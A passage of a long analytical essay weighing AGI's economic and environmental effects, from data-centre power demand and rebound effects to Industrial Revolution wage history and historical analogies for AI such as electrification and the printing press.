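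Data centres' emissions grow more slowly than their electricity use. The 70% rise in Kitson's title implies that each unit of electricity will cause about a sixth less carbon dioxide than now. The sources of this electricity differ greatly by region. By 2030, gas is likely to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70% in the European Union. The IEA's April projections put data-centre emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions.

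Data centres' share of global electricity use does not show the strain they can put on local grids. Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese financial outlet, reports from the November outlook that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets' current peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. If they ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. However, developers will not build everything they have planned, and they often request a larger grid connection than they need at first.

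The power demand of AI data centres can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so they need batteries to smooth it. American developers who cannot wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas power stations. Without the grid as a backup, these stations need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Satellite images show that about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA doubts that building a gas power station is always faster than waiting for a grid connection, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

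A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills. Suppose a grid costs £1 billion a year to run and customers use 10 TWh, so they pay a grid charge of 10p per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre adds 2 TWh and the existing lines can carry it, the charge falls to 8.3p. If the grid needs another £400 million a year for new lines, the charge rises to 11.7p, unless regulators make the data centre pay for them.

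Data centres could add to a polycrisis even with modest electricity use. The conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy costs in 2026, and a household whose bill rises again may blame the data centre, the government or both. Attackers have also targeted data centres in conflict zones, according to the IEA, and an attack on one country's computers could interrupt services in another.

### How much AI could save elsewhere

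In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that wide adoption of existing AI uses by companies could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, around 5% of energy-related emissions. The estimate excluded any breakthroughs AI might bring. The agency warned that nothing then under way would ensure such wide adoption.

Nicholas Stern and colleagues gave a higher estimate in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. This assumes that AI gets more power out of wind and solar plants and speeds up the switch to alternative proteins and to electric and shared cars. Much of the estimated cut therefore depends on what people choose to eat and drive.

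Data centres may emit 350 million tonnes in 2035. A quarter of the IEA's potential saving would offset those emissions, as would about a ninth of the lowest figure from Stern and colleagues. But data centres emit carbon whenever they run on fossil fuels, whereas the savings require thousands of companies to change how they work. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. An AI system also cannot improve a grid whose operator will not share the data, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

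### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it. This rebound effect can cancel some or all of the energy saved. If energy per task halves but the number of tasks triples, total energy use rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

Whether energy consumption rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to the lower price. If the price of a task falls in line with its energy use, total energy consumption rises whenever the elasticity is above 1. In the example, halving the price triples use, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6.

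AI's energy efficiency has improved much faster than this. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with simple AI text would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the growth to more users and to heavier uses such as AI agents. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

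Only part of that growth is rebound. The big AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and some of the new users came because the models had become more useful, regardless of price. The figures show that efficiency did not reduce AI's electricity use, but nobody has worked out how much of the growth came from efficiency and how much from more useful models.

Self-driving cars are a better test of how much AI could cut emissions in other sectors. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) brings together several studies of them. Smoother driving cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But people who can work or sleep on the way may accept longer commutes or give up the train, and cars also drive empty to their next passenger. Estimates of the extra travel range from 2% to 47%, so the net effect on operating emissions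 ranges from a 19% fall to a 16% rise. The break-even point is 27% more travel. One study found that self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones over their full life cycle, including manufacturing.

Rebound is weaker where people have little reason to use more. Cheaper heating, for example, doesn't lead people to heat an office to 30C. Rebound also does less harm when the extra energy is clean, as in Pérez-Ortiz's example of AI that turns the turbines in a wind farm to catch more wind. Governments can limit rebound with a carbon tax that keeps travel from becoming cheaper or a legal cap on total emissions. The estimates of avoided emissions are therefore most believable for countries that already have such policies.

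### Explosive growth and physical limits

Suppose AGI did raise growth to 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and energy use grew at the same rate. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. With energy use growing at a rate r, the number of years until waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight is

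t = ln(1,220 / 20) / ln(1 + r)

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it equals all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 139 | 295 |
| 10% | 43 | 91 |
| 30% | 16 | 33 |

An extra 1% of heat would directly warm the planet by about 0.6C. Pérez-Ortiz notes that feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, double or triple the effect of greenhouse gases. If they did the same here, the extra heat would eventually warm the planet by between 1.3C and 1.9C, on top of the warming from carbon dioxide.

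Carbon would become a problem sooner. If the fuel mix stayed the same, ten years of 30% annual growth would release as much carbon dioxide as 43 years at today's rate. Explosive growth would therefore need clean energy almost from the start.

Solar power avoids most of the waste-heat problem, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight without the panels. But to supply 1,220 terawatts, panels that turned a fifth of average sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 34 million square kilometres, an area larger than Africa.

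The usual reply is that output need not grow in step with energy use. A better medicine may take no more energy to make than a worse one, and a film uses hardly any more when another million people watch it. The IEA expects growth driven by AI to add relatively little to energy demand because it would occur mainly in knowledge-based services and rich countries, where extra output takes less energy.

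The reply is correct in principle, but explosive growth would require energy efficiency to improve very quickly. To keep energy growth to 3% a year while output grows by 30%, the energy used per unit of output would have to fall by 21% every year. After 16 years, output would be 67 times as large and each unit would take about a fortieth of the energy it takes today. Computing has improved even faster than that, but smelting aluminium and lifting an aircraft cannot, because physics sets a minimum for the energy they need. As computing became cheap, these activities would make up more of the economy, much as the "weak links" do in Charles Jones's account of growth.

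The energy needed for abundance therefore depends on what is produced. Cheap medicine, software and education could spread widely without much more energy, but having robots build everyone a large house and a private plane would take much more. Models of explosive growth often rely on machines that build more machines, which is closer to the second case, so the IEA's 1% to 4% is a poor guide to the energy such growth would use.

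None of this rules out a burst of explosive growth. Energy use could grow sixtyfold before waste heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight, and economic output could grow even more. Construction is a more immediate obstacle. Grid operators are already finding it difficult to provide the 50 gigawatts that the large AI projects need, and 30% growth in energy use would require another 6 terawatts, 120 times as much, in the first year alone.

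### Fourteen traps

Climate change may be one case of a wider pattern in which a practice helps people at first, then spreads across continents and becomes harmful and hard to give up. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) calls such practices Anthropocene traps, after the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth's systems. The paper applies to humanity the biological idea of an evolutionary trap, in which an animal prefers something that now harms it. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because they cannot tell it from plankton.

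One account describes four phases, using antibiotics as an example. People discover the drugs, and hospitals and farms come to depend on them. Resistant bacteria then spread between countries, but poor monitoring hides the danger. Finally, some infections resist every drug, while health systems can no longer manage without antibiotics.

The researchers identified the traps at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. They began with a questionnaire in which 28 employees named 61 processes that shape the Anthropocene. After four seminars on evolution, ten of the researchers submitted written suggestions for traps, which were combined and revised in two half-day workshops. Fourteen met all three criteria for a trap: it grew out of something useful, it harms human well-being globally or might do so in future, and it has a mechanism that makes escape harder.

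| Group | Traps |
|---|---|
| Global | Simplification, growth for growth's sake, overshoot, division, contagion |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in, chemical pollution, existential technology, technological autonomy, disinformation and misinformation |
| Structural | Short-termism, overconsumption, disconnection from the biosphere, loss of local social ties |

Three of the researchers then assessed each trap using data, published research and expert judgment. They concluded that 12 of the 14 could be in an advanced phase, and rated 45% of the interactions between pairs of traps as reinforcing and 3% as dampening. The rest were neutral or too uncertain to judge. This supports the idea that ecological and social crises feed one another, but the evidence is weak because people at one institute chose the traps, looked for ways of getting stuck and rated the connections themselves. The paper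 calls the assessment a first step.

In 2023, the list of traps already included technological autonomy, the danger that automated systems stop serving human needs. The researchers used AI and robotics as the indicator for this trap, and thought that it was growing but that society was not yet caught in it.

A later preprint, *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, considers AI's effect on all fourteen traps. It finds that AI strengthens the pursuit of growth for its own sake, infrastructure lock-in, arms races and people's disconnection from nature. AI may also counteract some traps through better information, greater efficiency and ecological research. The preprint attributes this mixed result to the institutions and economic incentives around AI, and calls for political reform.

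Gas power for data centres shows how infrastructure lock-in could work. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, but an AI chip may be out of date in five. A company that builds a plant to get its chips running in 2027 will still own the plant long after the chips are gone, and will want to keep selling the electricity. But demand from data centres is also helping to pay for long-duration batteries and new nuclear designs, which could later replace gas elsewhere. The outcome depends largely on whether companies can buy gas plants or these alternatives sooner.

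### Harm that no single data centre causes

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for a project funded by the German research ministry, looks for similar effects in particular industries. It defines systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from AI's place in the economy and infrastructure, rather than from the electricity and water it uses, and that spread from one sector to another through feedbacks.

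Their framework has three levels. The lowest consists of conditions such as concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy. These allow mechanisms such as rebound effects and path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. The results include depleted resources, pollution, the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and ecosystems and communities that recover less easily from shocks.

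Pérez-Ortiz gives an example from farming. A drone that sprays only the plants that need it reduces pesticide use on a field. But small farmers often cannot afford one, so large farms gain an advantage and buy up land. Large farms tend to grow a single crop, which depends on heavy pesticide use. The drone would count as a success if only pesticide use per field were measured, even if it helped spread the kind of farming that needs the most pesticide.

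A regulator can use the framework to identify possible harms, but not to estimate how large they are. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six people, two for each of three case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste. They say the interviews illustrate the framework and do not test it. They also chose to focus on risks, so the assessment cannot show whether AI does more harm than good.

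One proposal is for companies to assess a model's environmental effects before releasing it or building major infrastructure, and for regulators to weigh those effects against its social benefits. This would be hard for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot know whether customers will use it to save energy or to find oil. The proposal also includes independent checks on companies' environmental figures, which are more practical. The IEA also wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, since its projections depend on those data.

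### AI in sustainability science

Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* that AI could also help people understand the ecological crisis. They held a workshop with more than 20 scientists and used AI to help analyse over 8,500 publications. They examined how AI could help to collect data, make predictions and support decisions in eight areas, including oceans, fresh water, cities and connected shocks. They conclude that the potential is vast and the need urgent, provided that researchers deal with AI's environmental footprint, its biases and unequal access to it. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop and research assistance and employs two of the authors, which is a reason to seek independent support for these conclusions.

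Pérez-Ortiz cites a review of 792 articles, very few of which combined advanced AI with deep knowledge of sustainability. Environmental researchers relied heavily on satellite images, which are plentiful, and paid less attention to things that are harder to observe, such as soil health. More capable AI could build better soil models, but people would still have to collect the samples.

Better predictions would be valuable where much of the damage comes from being unprepared. Warmer seas, for instance, can produce swarms of jellyfish that block the cooling pipes of coastal power stations and force them to shut down. With a week's warning, a grid operator could arrange other supplies and avoid a blackout. But forecasts would not slow the warming itself, and governments have known for decades that burning less fossil fuel would. AGI could make clean energy cheaper, which would remove one reason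 for delay. It would do less to change the incentives of those who own gas plants and oil fields, because they would lose money if the world stopped using them.

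## The Industrial Revolution as evidence for both sides

Both sides of the argument about AGI use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. This shift to machine production began in Britain around 1760 and led to the world's dependence on fossil fuels. People who expect abundance usually look at the two centuries that followed, while people who expect worse crises look at what British workers experienced in the first few decades. Long before AI, historians disagreed over whether industrialisation had raised ordinary people's living standards, as "optimists" hold, or lowered them, as "pessimists" do. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the debate intensified during the Cold War because it was also about capitalism.

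### Two centuries of gains

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) charts six measures of human well-being from 1000 BC to AD 2000. Global life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until the nineteenth century, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its old peak. Income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. In 1800 most people were extremely poor and fewer than 1% lived in a democracy, but both measures have improved enormously since.

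Even great disasters hardly show up on these charts. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's people, and the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed about 4%, yet progress soon returned to its earlier path. Those who expect AGI to bring abundance can therefore argue that growth matters far more than the crises along the way. But as Muehlhauser acknowledges, we can't tell from history whether progress would survive a disaster worse than the Black Death, because no recorded catastrophe killed a larger share of humanity.

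He also says he only assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused these gains, and that the assumption could well be wrong. Most of the gains came late. World income per person rose by about half between 1800 and 1850, but almost tenfold in the twentieth century. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life. Holden Karnofsky, who reaches a similar verdict on his blog Cold Takes, adds that life has improved for humans, especially in countries that are now rich, but not for animals.

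### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published a book about English workers who stayed poor while their employers grew rich. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Allen calculated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay after inflation) rose by only 12%. Wages then began to catch up, rising by 123% over the next sixty years while output per worker rose by 90%.

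The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index, and other historians get very different results. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives these figures for the same sixty years:

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
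| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

In Gregory Clark's figures, wages kept up with output, so there was no pause to explain. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's index shows a pause in wages, though a less marked one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage figures.

Crafts accepts Allen's wage figures but disputes Allen's claim that workers' share of national income fell. Suppose a cotton worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for a shilling each, and earns 6 shillings. Machinery then lets her make 20 yards, but competition halves the price. Her cloth still sells for 10 shillings, and she still earns 6. If the price of bread hasn't changed, she can't buy any more of it, although she makes twice as much cloth and her share of the income is the same. The gain has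 gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

Something like this happened across the British economy. When Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, instead of what workers bought, they rise by 44% between 1780 and 1840. On this measure, labour's share of income rises from 57% to 59%, whereas in Allen's figures it falls from 55% to 49%. The share going to profits still grows, but landowners lose share instead of workers. Crafts used national accounts that did not exist when Allen wrote, so his figures for labour's share are probably better, and they weaken the claim that employers grew rich at workers' expense. They do not affect the evidence that living standards rose slowly, because living standards depend on what workers can buy with their wages.

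Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Their largest effect, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Population was also growing so fast that, on earlier patterns, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820, which was a good result by pre-industrial standards.

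He concludes that economists who want a precedent for rapid automation should look elsewhere. This is a problem for both sides, because if the new machines spread slowly, the period can't show that a fast technology would shrink labour's share or that workers would come through it safely.

### Hours, health and the choice of dates

*Industrialization, health and human welfare* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022) describes a broader measure of welfare than wages, combining income, life expectancy, working hours and inequality. By this measure, welfare in England fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800. Life expectancy rose by five years, which made up for falling wages but not for greater inequality and a working year that grew from about 2,500 hours to 3,200. Welfare then rose by 0.7% a year until 1850, when it was about 40% higher than in 1800 but only about a quarter higher than in 1760.

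AIER, an American free-market institute, uses the later starting date of 1800. It reports that welfare rose by 39% between then and 1850, faster than GDP per person, and presents the study as proof that industrialisation was good for the poorest. Gallardo Albarrán is gloomier, concluding from the same research that workers' lives did not improve drastically until after 1850.

Health is just as hard to judge. Life expectancy in England rose between about 1760 and 1820, then stagnated until the 1870s. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) reviews an influential estimate that life expectancy in the largest towns was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. In parts of Manchester, 33 toilets served 7,095 people.

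The estimate relies on records from only Glasgow, Liverpool and Manchester. Davenport finds that deaths among young children also rose in the countryside and abroad, and suspects that a more dangerous form of scarlet fever was a likelier cause than the factories. A life expectancy of 29 years was still higher than London's a century earlier, which one historian puts at 18 to 22.

A flat national average for life expectancy can also hide progress. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* reports that the urban population grew from 4.2 to 14 million during the stagnation. Towns were deadlier than villages, so this shift would have lowered the average unless conditions improved somewhere. The industrial towns were therefore less exceptional than their reputation suggests. Still, England had about fifty years of economic growth with almost no increase in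 life expectancy, which is a reason to doubt that wealth from AGI would quickly improve health.

### The handloom weavers

National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) follows the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. Spinning machines helped them at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weaving, and many former spinners took up the loom. At their peak, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

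Then factories began to install power looms. Weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to about 8 in 1820, when their real earnings were about a quarter of the peak. By the 1830s, people commonly described weavers as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but the timing suggests it was only part of the cause. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and the number of weavers was still rising. Weaving was easy to learn and other work was scarce, so overcrowding probably explains much of the early fall. The power loom then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s, a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

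David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had been wrong. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, though nobody has found direct proof.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, smashed machines they blamed for lower pay and lost work. Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death.

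The "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832 were larger. Farm workers and village craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 attacks across 45 counties, and in the second half of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They located the machines through farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without one.

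The comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or if something else caused both the purchases and the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Heavy clay affected how much wheat farmers grew, and wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. This method also linked machines to riots, but it estimated more than six riots for each extra machine, compared with about a third of a riot in the simpler calculation. Part of the difference may come from machines that no newspaper mentioned. The method would fail if soil affected unrest in some other way, such as through farm size.

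Riots were less common near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. Machines had a larger effect on rioting where landowners had enclosed common land and taken away another source of income. Both findings suggest that automation is most likely to cause unrest when people have no other way to support themselves.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet the riots also helped bring about political reform. They fit poorly with Turchin's emphasis on frustrated elites, although they never became a revolution.

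### Cotton, coal and the rest of the world

British wage figures leave out the people who grew the cotton. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people grew most of it. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe the growth in cotton production without mentioning slavery.

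The Industrial Revolution also hurt India's textile workers. Indian spinners had once made the best cotton yarn in the world, but Britain restricted imports of cotton cloth to protect its own wool and silk makers. Cotton goods grew from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later, and British cloth later took much of the Indian market.

Elsewhere, workers saw little benefit for a long time. In *The Hinge of Human History*, DeLong (2023) compares working-class wages in a sample of cities and finds that Leipzig was the only one where they were substantially higher in 1870 than in 1730. He doubts that even Leipzig's figures for the two centuries measure the same thing.

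One of Muehlhauser's six measures is the capacity to make war, which he uses as a rough guide to technology in general, since a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly goods. But for people outside Britain whom industrial armies conquered, that capacity was a threat.

In 1800 Britain burned coal mainly to heat homes, and as late as 1830 its steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower, roughly as much as a thousand modern cars. Railways and factories then made the economy depend on coal, and other countries followed. Anyone who judged the Industrial Revolution in 1900 would have counted cheap energy as a benefit and known almost nothing about the harm coal would do to the climate. People who judge AGI early could miss slow harms in the same way.

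### Why wages eventually rose

Allen's explanation is that new technology needed machines, factories and housing, and the money for them had to come from capitalists' profits and landowners' rents, because workers in his model save nothing. As profits rose, investment grew from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages rose along with productivity.

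This depends on machines being poor substitutes for workers. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only 2%. A new loom needed someone to mind it, and each round of investment made employers compete harder for workers.

Allen fitted the model to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. In a simulation without population growth, the pause disappeared. But if Crafts is right that labour's share hardly changed, then most of the shift in income from workers to owners that the model explains did not happen.

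Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks and workers' power, as in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). From the 1830s, railways and heavy industry created jobs in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. American methods based on standard parts made unskilled workers more productive. Crafts's figures suggest that the change began earlier, since the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

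Political and economic power affected who received the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Factory owners, however, agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that later growth was fairer because workers won the vote and the right to form unions. They also see the direction of technology as a choice, because employers could have used machines without imposing such long hours or close control.

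The timing suggests that investment and new tasks explain the first rise in wages better than political power does. Real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but few working men could vote before 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Political power better explains the later improvements in factory conditions and the ban on employing very young children.

### Would it happen again with AGI?

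In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected people to find new things to do and adapt quickly to new tools, and cited the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution as an example. New jobs did appear, but wages grew slowly for sixty years, so the Industrial Revolution is not a good example of quick adaptation.

Others use the same history as a warning. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) retells the story of Ricardo and the weavers. Knowable Magazine reports that Acemoglu and Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, want government intervention and retraining so that the gains from AI reach everyone.

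The new jobs of the nineteenth century depended on the limits of its machines. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't repair a locomotive or keep accounts. Even so, the spinners who became weavers had only about a generation before machines took that work too. If AI could learn new jobs as soon as they appeared, as Korinek and Suh suggest, displaced workers might not have even that long. Ricardo described the extreme case in an 1821 letter, writing that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. Current AI is still far from this, and the Industrial Revolution remains a useful precedent for optimists as long as AI is weak at judgment and practical work.

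Investment might also stop helping human workers. More looms raised the demand for people to operate them, but a data centre full of AI workers needs very few people, so building another would help human workers only in tasks that AI still couldn't do.

Speed is harder to assess. If AGI moved ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, as Hassabis expects, the sixty-year pause would last six years. Britain took 48 years to get from the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, when soldiers broke up a mass meeting for political reform in Manchester, to the Reform Act of 1867. At ten times the speed, that would take about five years, the length of one full British parliament. *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025) also suggests that workers could have a few years to adapt instead of decades, but it offers little evidence.

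A shorter pause would do less harm if the recovery also came ten times faster. Some of the recovery might, because AI could speed up invention and construction. But children wouldn't grow up any faster, and a 50-year-old accountant would still need years to qualify as a nurse. Rich countries start from a better position than Britain in 1800, because they already have unemployment benefits, public schools and universal suffrage.

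The vote may matter more this time, because workers' other sources of power could weaken. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative argues that workers will need political and bargaining power to share in the gains from AI, even if it creates new tasks for them. Nineteenth-century workers had few votes, but mill owners couldn't operate without their labor. Under AGI, workers would still have the vote, but strikes might no longer hurt employers, as Carvalho argues.

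## Other historical precedents and how to test them

People who argue about AGI also compare it with electricity, the printing press, nuclear weapons, the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the fall of Rome. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 descriptions of AI, from "the new electricity" to a weapon of mass destruction, and notes which policies each one tends to favour. With so many available, almost anyone can find a precedent for what they already believe. Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) suggests that policymakers use history to support their views rather than to inform them.

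### Four checks for an analogy

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix died of swine flu. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed a paralysing nerve disease. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss the case and advise decision makers to list the similarities and differences between past and present before drawing a lesson. They also recommend asking what new facts would change your mind, a question that a professor of public health raised during the flu debate.

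*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American officials decided in 1965 to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam. Many compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion. George Ball, a senior diplomat, pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, while South Vietnam had neither, but his colleagues kept the comparison. Khong concluded that people often choose precedents for superficial similarities. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) uses Khong's work to explain why Barack Obama's administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that reasoning from precedent has the same weaknesses whether someone is choosing a restaurant or deciding to invade Iraq.

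Their advice, together with Maas's questions about what each metaphor hides, suggests four checks:

1. Name the cause that produced the earlier outcome and would have to be at work again.
2. List the differences that would strengthen or weaken that cause.
3. Look for similar cases that turned out differently.
4. Ask what people who relied on the comparison would have predicted at the time, and whether it happened.

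The third check would have helped Ford. New flu strains had also appeared in 1957 and 1968, and both caused far milder pandemics than the one in 1918.

### Electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "normal technology" view, compare AI to electricity to argue that AI will change the economy slowly (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

The comparison with electrification goes back to the economist Paul David, who wrote in 1990, after American firms had been buying computers for years with little visible effect on productivity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) repeats David's figures. Around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. Both shares took until about the 1920s to reach half.

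A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric motors but kept many of the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor in each machine. Builders could then leave out the shafts, put up lighter single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But the old factories still ran, so replacing them early wasn't worth the cost.

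David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The rate rose in 13 of 14 industry groups. They attribute only part of the increase to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to prices, so employers had more reason to keep good workers and organise their work better.

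AI also requires reorganisation. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates the gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time people spent using it. Even if it had saved all that time, the gain would have been under 4%.

Two differences weaken the comparison. A factory owner needed a new building, whereas an office can use AI on the computers it already has. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could also plan the reorganisation, write the new software and train the staff. Where it could do an entire job, an employer might need to change little more than when hiring a person. Laws, liability and the need to win customers' trust would still cause delays.

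The delay was not fixed, even for electricity. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, much later than the Americans built their regional networks, yet by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Latecomers could copy designs that worked. Devine (1983) describes the change from steam to electric motors as perhaps the fastest and most complete of all energy transitions, although it is a standard example of slow adoption.

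David's comparison did well on the fourth check. He had argued that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. But it slowed again after about ten years, whereas the electric factory helped start a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. David and Wright had warned against expecting computers to follow the same curve as electrification. In a later paper, David still defended the comparison against sceptics who saw little in common between the two technologies.

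According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the average since the Second World War, so AI has not yet produced an obvious surge. People who expect AI to have little effect and people who expect a large effect later would both have predicted this figure. The electricity precedent is good evidence that a technology can be impressive for years before it raises productivity, but it gives no reason to expect that AGI will take forty years to do so.

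### The printing press

In 2023 Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that generative AI could transform human thought more than anything since the invention of printing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses printing as a warning in *Nexus* (2024), because presses spread witch-hunting manuals as readily as science.

Economists took a long time to find the economic benefits of the printing press. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500, but that economists had found no effect on national productivity or income per person. He compared cities instead, and found that those with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. On the economics site VoxEU, he puts the advantage at 21 percentage points, when the average city grew by 30%.

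Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press. Printers spread outwards from there, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier, but they had not been growing faster before the presses arrived. This method also showed a large effect. Dittmar thinks the growth came partly from textbooks that taught merchants to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit, and port cities with presses gained the most.

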